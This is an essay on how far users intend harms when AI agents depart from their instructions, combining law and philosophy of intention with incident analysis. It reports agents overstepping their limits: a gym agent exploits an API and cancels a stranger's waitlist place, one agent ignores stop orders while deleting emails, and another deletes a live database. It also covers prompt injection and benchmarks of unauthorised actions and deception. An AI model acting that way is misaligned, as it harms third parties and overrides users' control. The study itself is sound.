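# When an AI agent departs from its instructions: how far the user intended the result

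## A gym booking and the question it raises

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal set by a user, choosing the steps and carrying them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account. The user usually states the goal in a sentence or two and leaves the steps to the agent. Sometimes the agent does more than the instructions covered, or something different, and someone else is worse off as a result. People have long asked how far someone who instructs an employee, a messenger or an accomplice should count as having intended the outcome. Much of that question is open again when the instructions go to software.

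Australia's ABC News reported a small example on 10 August 2026. Andrew Bird, a Melbourne man who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, was tired of competing for places in popular gym classes, so he gave the job to an AI agent. He ran it on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts and takes instructions over WhatsApp. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The events took place in April, according to a BBC report that the Cypriot news site SigmaLive reposted as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*.

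The agent found two holes in the gym's booking software. The limit on how far ahead a member could book did not apply to commands sent straight to the API, the channel programs use to reach the booking system, so the agent booked classes months early. Worse, the command for cancelling a reservation did not check whose reservation it was. The agent tried this on a stranger who was first on a waitlist where Bird was fourth, and the stranger lost their place. The agent wrote to Bird, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already" (quoted in The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*).

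Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it could not put the stranger back because the commands for booking a class and joining a waitlist did check identity. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the queue. Bird then had the agent draft an email to the software provider disclosing the flaw and approved sending it.

Nearly all the evidence for this comes from Bird. ABC worked from chat logs and screenshots he supplied, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026). His job made some readers sceptical. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found that the top-voted commenter in a Reddit thread on the story took his claims with "a huge grain of salt". Bird has since deleted his blog post about it and declined a BBC interview. However, the security firm Aikido rebuilt the gym's two flaws in a mock booking site, ran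 the same model on OpenClaw, and saw it exploit both. This makes Bird's story easy to believe, though it doesn't prove it.

### What he asked for, and when

The Next Web, Information Age and the BBC quote the agent's messages but mostly paraphrase the user's. This hardly matters for the booking request. ABC reports in its opening lines, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in *Incident 1642*, that he asked for a spot in one of the gym's coveted morning classes, and no other account adds to this.

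The waitlist request is harder to judge. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports it as an instruction: he "asked it to move him up a waitlist". The Next Web and Information Age, which both follow ABC closely, report that he asked whether the agent could do it. The question version is better supported. That may not help his case much, since "can you pass the salt?" is also phrased as a question but understood as a request. Still, a person who asks whether something is possible can fairly expect a reply before anything happens, particularly when it affects other people's places in a queue.

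Reports differ on whether the agent removed the stranger before or after Bird asked about the waitlist. The Next Web, citing ABC, reports that the agent had already done so while testing what the API would allow, and told Bird when he asked. The Hacker News also reports that the agent ran that test unasked. In TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), Bird asked whether he could move higher and the agent then made the cancellation. The Axios and BBC reports read the same way. The agent's message fits either version, because "already" could refer to a test run an hour or a few seconds earlier. Bird's blog post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, does not settle the order. He wrote that the agent could bump other members off the waitlist, but did not mention that it had done so to anyone or that he had made a waitlist request.

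ABC had the logs, so its order of events deserves the most weight, but the other order is still possible, and the difference matters for judging how far Bird intended the result. If the cancellation came first, the agent's only instruction was to book a class, and Bird had said nothing close to asking it to remove a stranger. If the cancellation came second, he had just raised the subject of getting ahead of the people in front of him. According to the BBC, he had also just learned that the agent had got him into classes against the gym's rules.

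In the public argument over the case, the two sides each had a point, but about different messages. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted by The Next Web, objected that Bird had invited the result by asking to go to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way of getting there. Lawrence Bonk of Engadget wondered whether users are now supposed to specify "no hacking" when they ask for a gym class. Bonk's reply applies to the booking request but not to the waitlist question. Roth's objection doesn't apply to the cancellation if it happened before Bird brought up the waitlist. Whatever the order, Roth is right that nobody moves from fourth to first in a queue unless three other people end up behind them. Some loss to strangers was therefore part of what Bird was asking about, even if he wasn't asking about removing one of them.

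### Act, intent and liability

"Was it his fault?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whose act the cancellation was. Attributing an act to the user means treating what the agent did as the user's own act, whatever the user had in mind. A manager who signs a letter without reading it has made every statement in it, including any false ones. The AI Incident Database lists Bird as the person who deployed the system, and names Anthropic and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, as its alleged developers. "Deployer" more often means a business that builds a model into a product and sets its permissions, but Bird did some of this himself. He set up the bot and later wrote that he "gave it permission to act on my behalf inside a real system." That statement makes it easier to attribute the agent's acts to him, but it does not show that he intended any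 particular one.

Whether he meant it is a separate question. Attributing intent means treating the user as having meant the act or its result, and the manager with the unread letter clearly did not mean the false statement. Axios's rough rule for the recent AI break-ins is that humans set the objective and the agents improvised the means. This is about right for Bird's early bookings, but it fits the waitlist less well because the objective there already involved other people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions did not explicitly outline. That is a useful warning sign but far too broad as a test of intent, since a request to book a class does not outline logging in or choosing a time slot either, and any user intends those.

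Most people care about who should pay or be punished, and that can be someone who neither did the act nor meant it. An employer, for example, may owe compensation for an injury that a delivery driver causes while making deliveries. "Software is not a legal person," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC, and only a legal person can be liable. Delaney said that those who might be liable included the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and even the operator of the vulnerable booking system. Existing Australian law could apply to someone who acted recklessly, or to a business that supplied a defective service. Who is liable would depend on what the user had authorised, what risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. Delaney called this an unknown area of liability.

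The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, classified the episode as "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. ASD (2026) wrote that removing the other customer achieved the requested task in an unintended way that the user "didn't explicitly approve". This assumes that Bird had asked to move up the list, as in the Axios version of events. The lack of explicit approval also leaves open whether Bird intended the removal, because people intend many things they never explicitly approve. Someone who asks a taxi driver to hurry to the airport, for example, intends the driver to take the motorway.

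ASD also advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a person review and approve their actions, especially where those actions may affect other users. The notice dates from August, so it cannot show what Bird knew in April. It does make it harder for later users to claim that nobody could have foreseen such an outcome, though how much this weakens their position depends on the kind of fault at issue.

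### Four levels of fault

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on for their criminal statutes, grades fault by the person's state of mind. Suppose a man shovels snow off his roof and some lands on a neighbour's car.

- **Purpose** means aiming at the result: he shovels in order to bury the car.
- **Knowledge** means being practically certain of the result without necessarily wanting it: he only wants a clear roof, but he can see the car directly below.
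- **Recklessness** means consciously running a serious and unjustified risk: he knows the neighbour often parks there, thinks the car may well be there now, and shovels without looking.
- **Negligence** means failing to notice a risk of that kind which a reasonable person would have noticed: the possibility of a car never enters his head, though anyone careful would have checked.

For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross departure from ordinary standards of conduct, so a moment's inattention is not enough. Australia's federal Criminal Code ranks mental states in a similar way, with "intention" at the top. Under that code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. In everyday speech, "he intended it" covers about the same cases and seldom more, so most people would not say that a man who recklessly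 took a chance with the car intended to bury it.

Bird says he had no intention of cancelling anyone's place. If that is true, he did not act with purpose, but he may still have been reckless. Recklessness depends on what he thought might happen when he sent each message, so the disputed order of events matters. Someone asking for a gym class in April 2026 could honestly not have thought that strangers might lose their places. That is harder to claim if Bird knew the agent had just broken the booking limit when he raised the waitlist with it, and the cancellation followed.

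### Why one instruction can lead to different actions

The man moves the snow himself and can more or less see where it will land. An agent's user is less able to foresee the result, since the same instruction may produce a cancellation one evening and an ordinary booking the next.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, the standard formula is

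*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that spreads the choice out when it is high and concentrates it on the top-scoring token when it is low. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The commands that an agent sends to a website are made of tokens as well, so its actions come out of the same lottery as its sentences.

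Small differences grow because each draw depends on everything before it. For example, a model asked to book a class might have a 90 percent chance of opening the ordinary booking page and a 10 percent chance of looking at the API first (the numbers are invented). On the second path, the text now includes the list of available commands, including the cancel command, and a step that had almost no chance before becomes a real possibility. TechRepublic reports that Aikido's ten test conversations came to 1,130 messages and tool calls, or about 113 each, so there were many points at which the paths could diverge.

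The model broke the mock gym's booking limit in nine of the ten runs and cancelled another member's reservation in two. Chance was not the only cause of the differences between runs, because the opening prompts also varied. All of the prompts pointed the model at the site's API or backend, and Aikido published no comparison with a plain booking request, so these counts are a poor guide to what a user like Bird should have expected.

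Aikido's other figure isolates the randomness better. At 16 decision points that Aikido sampled, the model's most common choice had an average probability of 96.38 percent. If a run had to pass 16 such points in a row, the probability of making the most common choice every time would be 0.9638¹⁶, or about 55 percent, and somewhat less if the odds varied from point to point. Nearly half of such runs would therefore include at least one less common choice, even though the model is highly predictable at each step.

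A user who instructs an agent sets off a range of possible outcomes, some more likely than others, and usually sees neither the range nor the probabilities. How far the user should be treated as having intended the actual outcome depends on several things. The first is what the instruction permitted, given its wording, its circumstances and any unstated limits, and how often agents exceed those limits. The next questions are how to treat results the user wanted but that the agent reached by a route the user never chose, and what the likelihood of a departure implies about the user's state of mind. The law has rules for people who instruct others, covering crimes that go beyond what was asked, negligence, and, in agency law, authority given beforehand and approval given afterwards. Developers and deployers may also share responsibility. Intent also has to be proved from prompts, logs and repeated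 runs, and ordinary people have their own views about users whose agents went too far.

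## What an instruction covers, and how often agents go past it

An instruction leaves most of the job unspecified. In *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller, Alice, who asks an agent for an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. She does not say whether a connecting flight is acceptable, whether the $250 has to include taxes, or what the agent should do if no flight qualifies. The agent's software finds a seat listed at $235, taxes and seat fees add $28, and Alice pays $263. The fare was literally under $250, but most people would still think the agent had overspent, because someone who names a budget usually means the total they will pay.

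### What goes without saying

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people convey more than they say. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975) he argued that listeners assume speakers cooperate by giving enough information for the purpose and no more, saying what they believe, keeping to the point and being clear. When the words alone fall short of this, listeners infer whatever the remark needs to make sense. In Grice's example, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, since the remark would otherwise be pointless.

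Someone who sets a task also permits the ordinary steps needed to complete it. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe had an agent arrange for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes. The agent settled the time by email, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told him when the job was done. Its use of the camera is surprising, but it served the errand and harmed nobody, and Greenstein described the episode as a success. His request would not have covered breaking into a neighbour's camera for a better view.

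Users leave limits unsaid for the same reason they leave permissions unsaid. A speaker who says no more than necessary won't forbid things that no sensible listener would do. A diner who orders soup doesn't add that the waiter mustn't take it from another table. Likewise, a user who never typed "no hacking" has not allowed hacking. Silence is stronger evidence of permission when the user had a reason to object. If an agent reports that it can only get a place by removing somebody else, and the user replies "carry on", the removal has become part of what the user asked for.

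Speakers can also cancel what they would otherwise imply, as Grice noted. "Get me into that class, I don't care how" gives an agent more choice of methods than "get me into that class", though few people would read "I don't care how" as permission to threaten the instructor.

All this depends on background knowledge that the speaker and listener share, which agents sometimes lack. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a trial in February 2026 in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents running on OpenClaw, the program Bird used. One early instruction was to check email and respond when appropriate. The agent answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop, and the researchers needed several days to get the wording right. A human assistant would have known that "when appropriate" rules out replying twice to the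 same email, so the limit was part of the instruction even though the agent missed it. An owner who has seen this happen has less reason to trust the agent to recognize the next unstated limit. That matters in judging whether he was careless, but it doesn't mean he asked for the repeated emails.

Wu and colleagues measure a departure against what the user privately means to authorise, which the agent cannot observe. When someone else has been harmed, it is fairer to measure it against what the user's words and the circumstances convey. Otherwise users could narrow the instruction afterwards by citing reservations they never expressed.

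### What developers tell their models to assume

Grice's listener is a person whose background knowledge comes from living among other people, whereas an AI agent's comes from training. Two of the largest developers have published what they want their models to assume.

OpenAI tells its models, in its public rules for their behavior (the Model Spec), to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter and to use the context to work out what the user wants. Since 2025 the Model Spec has included rules for agents. An agent should keep to a scope agreed with the user, which includes the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects the user will accept and when it should stop and ask. It should try to avoid side effects the user would not want, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI also wants its models to treat text in web pages, files and tool outputs as information, without obeying any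 orders in it.

Anthropic wants its Claude models to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", according to the constitution it published for them in January 2026. Claude should consider the user's immediate request, the deeper goal behind it, and unstated standards the user would expect, such as keeping a program in the same coding language. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Claude should also stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and report that it cannot complete a task rather than get round a safeguard.

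Both companies' rules treat an instruction as including limits the user didn't state. This helps a user who kept a request short, because the developer had announced that its model would fill in those limits. How much it helps depends on whether the models follow the rules, and Anthropic's constitution had been public for about three months when Bird's agent removed a stranger from a waitlist.

Both companies describe something close to what Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, called alignment in 2018. His essay "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Researchers now usually call this intent alignment. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill, so an assistant who buys you apples, thinking you like them, is aligned even if you prefer oranges. It also concerns what the person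 wants the AI to do, which can differ from the results the person wants. For example, a homeowner may want the neighbour's tree gone without wanting the gardener to cut it down.

The "intent" in "intent alignment" is the agent's, so the definition doesn't establish what the user intended. But whether an agent is aligned in this sense affects how much its behaviour reveals about the user. If a skilled assistant who is trying to follow your wishes does something unusual, that is some evidence that you wanted it. The evidence is much weaker if the agent often misreads people or is pursuing something else.

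### Why agents depart from their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 kinds of pressure on agents to overstep, based on 44 documented cases and earlier research. Five come from the user's instructions or settings, such as a vague scope or conflicting goals. The other nine come from the agent's surroundings, such as a forged approval or a proper procedure that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. A coarser grouping is enough for judging what the user intended.

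Ambiguous instructions leave the most room to argue that the user intended the result. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was an old backup with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the agents deleted the backup. The user plainly intended the agent to delete useless files, and "tidying" can include deleting old backups, but the agent's mistake about which files were useless does not change what the user intended. It would be different if the user had been vague on purpose, hoping for a result they did not want to ask for, though the wording alone may not reveal that.

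In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her own account, which Willison (2026) quotes. The instruction was clear, but the inbox was too big for the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The software compressed the earlier conversation to make it fit, which is called compaction, and Yue says her instruction disappeared in the process. The agent then began deleting everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", and finally ran to the computer to shut it down.

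Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempted deletion.

Yue had expressly forbidden the deletions beforehand and ordered the agent to stop three times, which is about as strong as evidence gets that she did not intend them. The lost instruction does not fully explain what happened. By Yue's account, the compaction came before the deletions, so it cannot have removed her orders to stop, yet the agent carried on. She had also gone through its settings beforehand to remove every line telling it to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. She called the incident a "rookie mistake" because the routine had worked for weeks on a small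 test inbox and she had become overconfident. She was admitting to carelessness, which is consistent with not having intended the result.

An agent can also remember its goal but choose a destructive way of reaching it. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent called Cursor, running the same model as Bird's agent, was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. It was in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes, when it came across a credentials mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups. According to Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, the deletion took nine seconds and caused an outage of more than 30 hours, although the company later recovered the data. When the founder,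 Jer Crane, demanded an explanation, the agent replied, "you never asked me to delete anything," and said it had acted on its own.

That reply may not describe what led to the deletion, even though it reads like a confession, because the model composed it afterwards in answer to a question. The deletion cut off Crane's own customers, which is better evidence that he did not intend it. Yue's agent harmed her too, and nobody supposes that either of them wanted what happened. Intent is much harder to judge when a shortcut gives the user what they asked for but harms a stranger, as at Bird's gym.

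Some departures are plain errors. An agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup, wiped it and apologised for a typo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Another deleted a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Neither user intended the loss, but on Christiano's definition the agents may have been aligned throughout. Clearer wording would probably not have helped. The users could only have protected their files by giving the agent less access or keeping another copy.

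Agents also follow instructions from people with no authority to give them. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Wu and colleagues describe a milder version in which a booking site advertises business class for $40 more and the agent treats the advertisement as Alice's preference. In the OpenClaw trial that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the whole email account, asked her to confirm even though she had no authority over the account, and went ahead. In cases like this, the outsider intended the act. The owner had only given the agent access, and the agent could not reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

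Real incidents often mix these causes. At PocketOS the agent chose to delete something, but its task was in the staging environment, so it may also have mistaken the live volume for a test one. The same files would be missing whether or not it made that mistake.

### How often agents go too far in tests

The most direct measurements come from AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues built from their 44 cases and released in October 2026. Each task has an instruction, a set of criteria for completing it, and a set of actions the instruction does not authorise. A run counts as a departure if the agent performs any of those actions, whether or not harm follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post from the user's account. One agent posted sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct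 fix, so it completed the task but departed from the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues produced 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to healthcare, by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure in the original cases. They ran four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. This made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Every task could be completed by an authorised or an unauthorised route, and a simulated user replied if the agent asked a question.

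The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. It was almost the same, 19.1 percent, among the 6,327 runs that completed the task. Across the 24 configurations, the completion rate was uncorrelated with the rate of unauthorised actions, so a user cannot tell from a completed task whether the agent took one.

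Extra reasoning did not help either. Agents departed from their instructions in 19.3 percent of runs at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. On 91 matched pairs of tasks, they departed in 17.9 percent of runs when the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8 percent when it would not, a gap that could easily be chance. On 87 other pairs, ordinary pressures with no attacker involved led to departures more often than planted instructions did, at 23.5 percent compared with 17.6 percent.

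Agents departed from their instructions in 14.0 percent of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of other runs. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and field, the odds of a departure were still 40 percent lower in runs with a consultation. They treat this only as an association. Agents may be more likely to ask when a boundary is easy to see, in which case asking prevented nothing. The simulated user was also convenient to consult, since it was always available and had instructions to refuse anything unauthorised.

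A language model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on unauthorised actions in 97. In one of the other three, the user had asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human thought this exceeded the instruction, while the model classed it as harmless context. They agreed on what had been sent but disagreed about what "dates" covered.

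Stating the limits can greatly reduce unauthorised actions. In an experiment with OverEager-Gen, their earlier benchmark from May 2026, Qu and colleagues ran 76 coding tasks with and without a passage stating what the user consented to. They tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with different underlying models. Removing the passage raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 0.0 to 17.1 percent with GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model, and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

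The size of this effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 tasks by hand, and when they varied several other features of the tasks at the same time, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Even so, the user authorised the same actions in both versions of each task, and only the agent's chance of keeping to them changed. A user who leaves the limits unstated therefore doesn't authorise anything more, but runs a greater risk that the agent will exceed those limits.

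The same group then built *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test that adapts to the agent. It combines 24 kinds of overreach with five ways of expressing consent, or its absence, for 120 combinations in all. For each combination, a program estimates how often the agent oversteps, using a Beta(α, β) distribution in which α and β both start at 1. A run with an overreach adds 1 to α and a run without one adds 1 to β, so the mean of the distribution, α / (α + β), moves towards the observed rate. Before each round, the program draws a random value from every distribution and favours the combinations with the highest draws, but gives each kind of overreach at least 15 runs. It also adds a little pressure to each task.

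Across 10,000 runs, 19.51 percent triggered an overreach. The rate was 4.80 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex in Google's Gemini CLI and 57.20 percent for GLM-5 in OpenHands, an agent that had looked very safe in the earlier benchmark. The rates for Sonnet 4.6, which both benchmarks used, are startlingly different:

| Agent | OverEager-Gen, 500 tasks | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
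| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands ranked best on the earlier benchmark and worst on SNARE, with the same model. One likely reason is that the earlier benchmark counted only specific forbidden actions, while SNARE also counts any file the agent adds or removes without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change. SNARE's search for weak spots probably contributed too. The gap of more than 40 points shows how much these rates depend on the test.

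METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had listed 44 incidents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by June 2026. It took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating, and 24 from public documents. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Elements of both appear in 25 incidents, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. Deception is relevant to intent because users rarely ask for the steps that an agent hides from them.

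The catalogue cannot show how often users wanted what their agents did, because METR includes only incidents that clearly went against the user's intention. A doubtful case like Bird's might not qualify. Readers also cannot use the catalogue to compare developers. Anthropic's safety reports supplied 21 of the entries, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail than others do.

### From test rates to ordinary use

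Zhang and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The figures come from AuthorizationBench, which includes only tasks where overstepping is more likely than usual. Each of its 286 tasks is based on a case in which an agent had overstepped and includes some pressure to do so again, and 118 contain malicious text.

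Suppose that a share *s* of ordinary tasks contains pressure of this kind, and that agents depart from their instructions in a share *r* of those tasks and a share *r*₀ of the rest. The overall rate is then

*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *r*₀

AuthorizationBench estimates *r*, but none of these tests measures *s*. If *s* were 2 percent (an invented figure) and *r* were 19.2 percent, departures under pressure would occur in about one of every 260 tasks overall. Someone who gave an agent 200 tasks would then have about a 54 percent chance of at least one such departure, if the tasks were independent.

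Qu and colleagues are more careful about SNARE. They call their figures elicitation rates, which measure how often their method can provoke an overreach, and they warn that an even sample of unmodified tasks would produce fewer overreaches. The near match between SNARE's 19.51 percent and AuthorizationBench's 19.2 percent is a coincidence, because the two tests count different things on different tasks. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, and were not trying to estimate a rate.

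The tests may also miss departures that would occur in ordinary use. AuthorizationBench counts only the unauthorised actions on each task's list, so an agent that oversteps in some other way passes. It also stops each run after about five minutes or 35 turns, while people leave agents running for hours. A user's own experience can also make departures seem rarer than they are. Yue had weeks of good results from a small test inbox, but she could learn little from them about what the agent would do with a full one.

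## When a wanted result comes by a route the user did not choose

When an agent departs from its instructions and gets the user something they wanted, as at Andrew Bird's gym, it can be hard to believe the user who says "I never meant that." Philosophers have been trying for about seventy years to work out when that claim is true.

### One act under several descriptions

Much of that work starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). In her best-known example, a man pumps water into the cistern of a house, and somebody has poisoned the water. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the people inside, and these are four descriptions of one act. If he doesn't know about the poison, he fills the cistern intentionally but poisons the household unintentionally. Donald Davidson, whose essays shaped much of the later debate, gave a more everyday example,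 which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells. Someone flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. The person does all of these things but doesn't alert the burglar intentionally.

Whether Bird intended what the agent did depends on how we describe the action. "Getting Bird into a class" and "evading the gym's booking limit" both describe the same command.

Anscombe also imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. Both lists should match the basket. If both say "butter" but the basket holds margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper's list is fine and his mistake is in what he took. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

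A prompt is like the shopper's list. If the agent does something else, the mistake is in what it did, and we shouldn't rewrite the request to match what happened. But a matching result doesn't show that the user chose how the agent got it. If a friend takes your list to the shop and steals the butter, the basket will still match the list. Likewise, Bird's early bookings got him a class, as he had asked, but by a route he hadn't chosen.

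Anscombe imagined a person who directs the construction of a building only by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving any reports. This person could know what was being done without looking, as we know what our own hands are doing. But he would have to decide every detail in the right order, which she thought would take a superhuman imagination. A user who types one line to an AI agent has decided very little, and learns what the agent did by reading its messages, as a bystander would. On Anscombe's view, most of the agent's steps are therefore not things the user does intentionally.

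### Foreseen but not intended

Suppose the man at the pump finds out about the poison and carries on because he wants his wages. According to Michael Bratman's account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he still need not intend to poison anyone. Bratman thought of intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends a result looks for ways to achieve it, rules out options that would get in its way, and adjusts if things go wrong, but people don't do this for every result they foresee.

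Bratman compared two bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill children in the school next door. The other bombs the school to kill the children and terrorise the population. If somebody evacuates the school the night before, the terror bomber has to find another target while the factory bomber carries on as planned, which shows that only the terror bomber intended the deaths.

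The same is true of much smaller harms. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), following Bratman, gives the example of someone taking food from the fridge before another person who wants it can get there. Similarly, whoever books the last place in a popular class keeps somebody else out, but nobody thinks they intended to.

The man at the pump isn't excused just because he doesn't intend the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), once he knows about the poison, he poisons the household *intentionally*, even though he does not *intend* to. People use "intentionally" more broadly than "intend", especially for bad side effects. A user who has watched an agent delete other people's files on every run, and then runs it again, is in the same position as the man at the pump.

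### Wanted results that arrive by luck

A person can also want a result, cause it, and still not have brought it about intentionally. In one of Davidson's examples, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the desire leads to the result in the wrong way. The climber arguably doesn't act at all, but the man in another of Davidson's examples does. He shoots at an enemy and misses, and the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

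Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop dealt with the climber case by adding a sensitivity condition. If the rope had been stickier, a climber letting go on purpose would have opened his hand differently, but a nervous jerk would have been the same. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser dealt with the pigs case by requiring events to at least roughly follow the person's plan.

Chance can also change the route, as the pigs did. Ashton (2020), in *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, imagines a gust of wind blowing a delivery drone into a no-fly zone. The drone did not intend to go there, and its estimates support this. It had expected a journey of 3.4 units, the length of the route around the zone, while the straight route through it would have been 2.8 units.

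Unlike a gust of wind, an AI agent picks a route because it leads to the user's goal, and it would try another if the website were different. So its behaviour can easily meet the sensitivity condition.

Peacocke, in *Holistic Explanation* (1979), and Bishop, in *Natural Agency* (1989), discussed cases where the causal chain from a person's intention to her movement runs through someone else's choices. In one example, a neurologist sees from a paralysed patient's brain that she intends to raise her arm, and decides to stimulate the nerves that raise it. The arm moves as she intended, and would have moved differently if she had intended something else, but raising it seems to be the neurologist's act. Peacocke ruled out any chain that passes through another person's intentions. Bishop thought this too strict, because a helper might only be keeping the patient's own nerves working. He proposed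 instead that if anyone is monitoring the movement and correcting it, it must be the person whose action it is.

By Bishop's standard, Bird did not perform the individual steps at the gym. The agent read the server's replies and chose each command, and Bird heard about it afterwards.

But Peacocke and Bishop were writing about bodily movements, and their conditions don't carry over directly to delegation. Someone who hires a killer intends the death, even if the killer uses poison when the client expected a gun, because the client planned to leave the method to the killer. Similarly, a user who leaves the steps to an agent can intend the result they asked for, whichever route the agent takes. However, the killer's client asked for the harm itself, while Bird asked for a place in a class, which is harmless, and only the route to it was objectionable.

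*Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) ties what people can intend to the decision they are facing. Someone choosing between a bus, a tram and walking to the station may intend to take the bus or the tram without picking which, since both leave from the same stop. That person has not intended to steal a car, although this would also get them to the station. By the same reasoning, a user who leaves the method open intends the agent to use one of the methods the user had in mind, and those seldom include breaking into something.

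### How close is too close?

If people could separate means from side effects as finely as they liked, hardly anyone would count as intending harm. Philippa Foot gave the classic example in 1967. A stout man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. If they blow him up, they can't say that they only meant to blast him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, the question of how close a harm must be to the chosen means before it is implausible to deny intending it.

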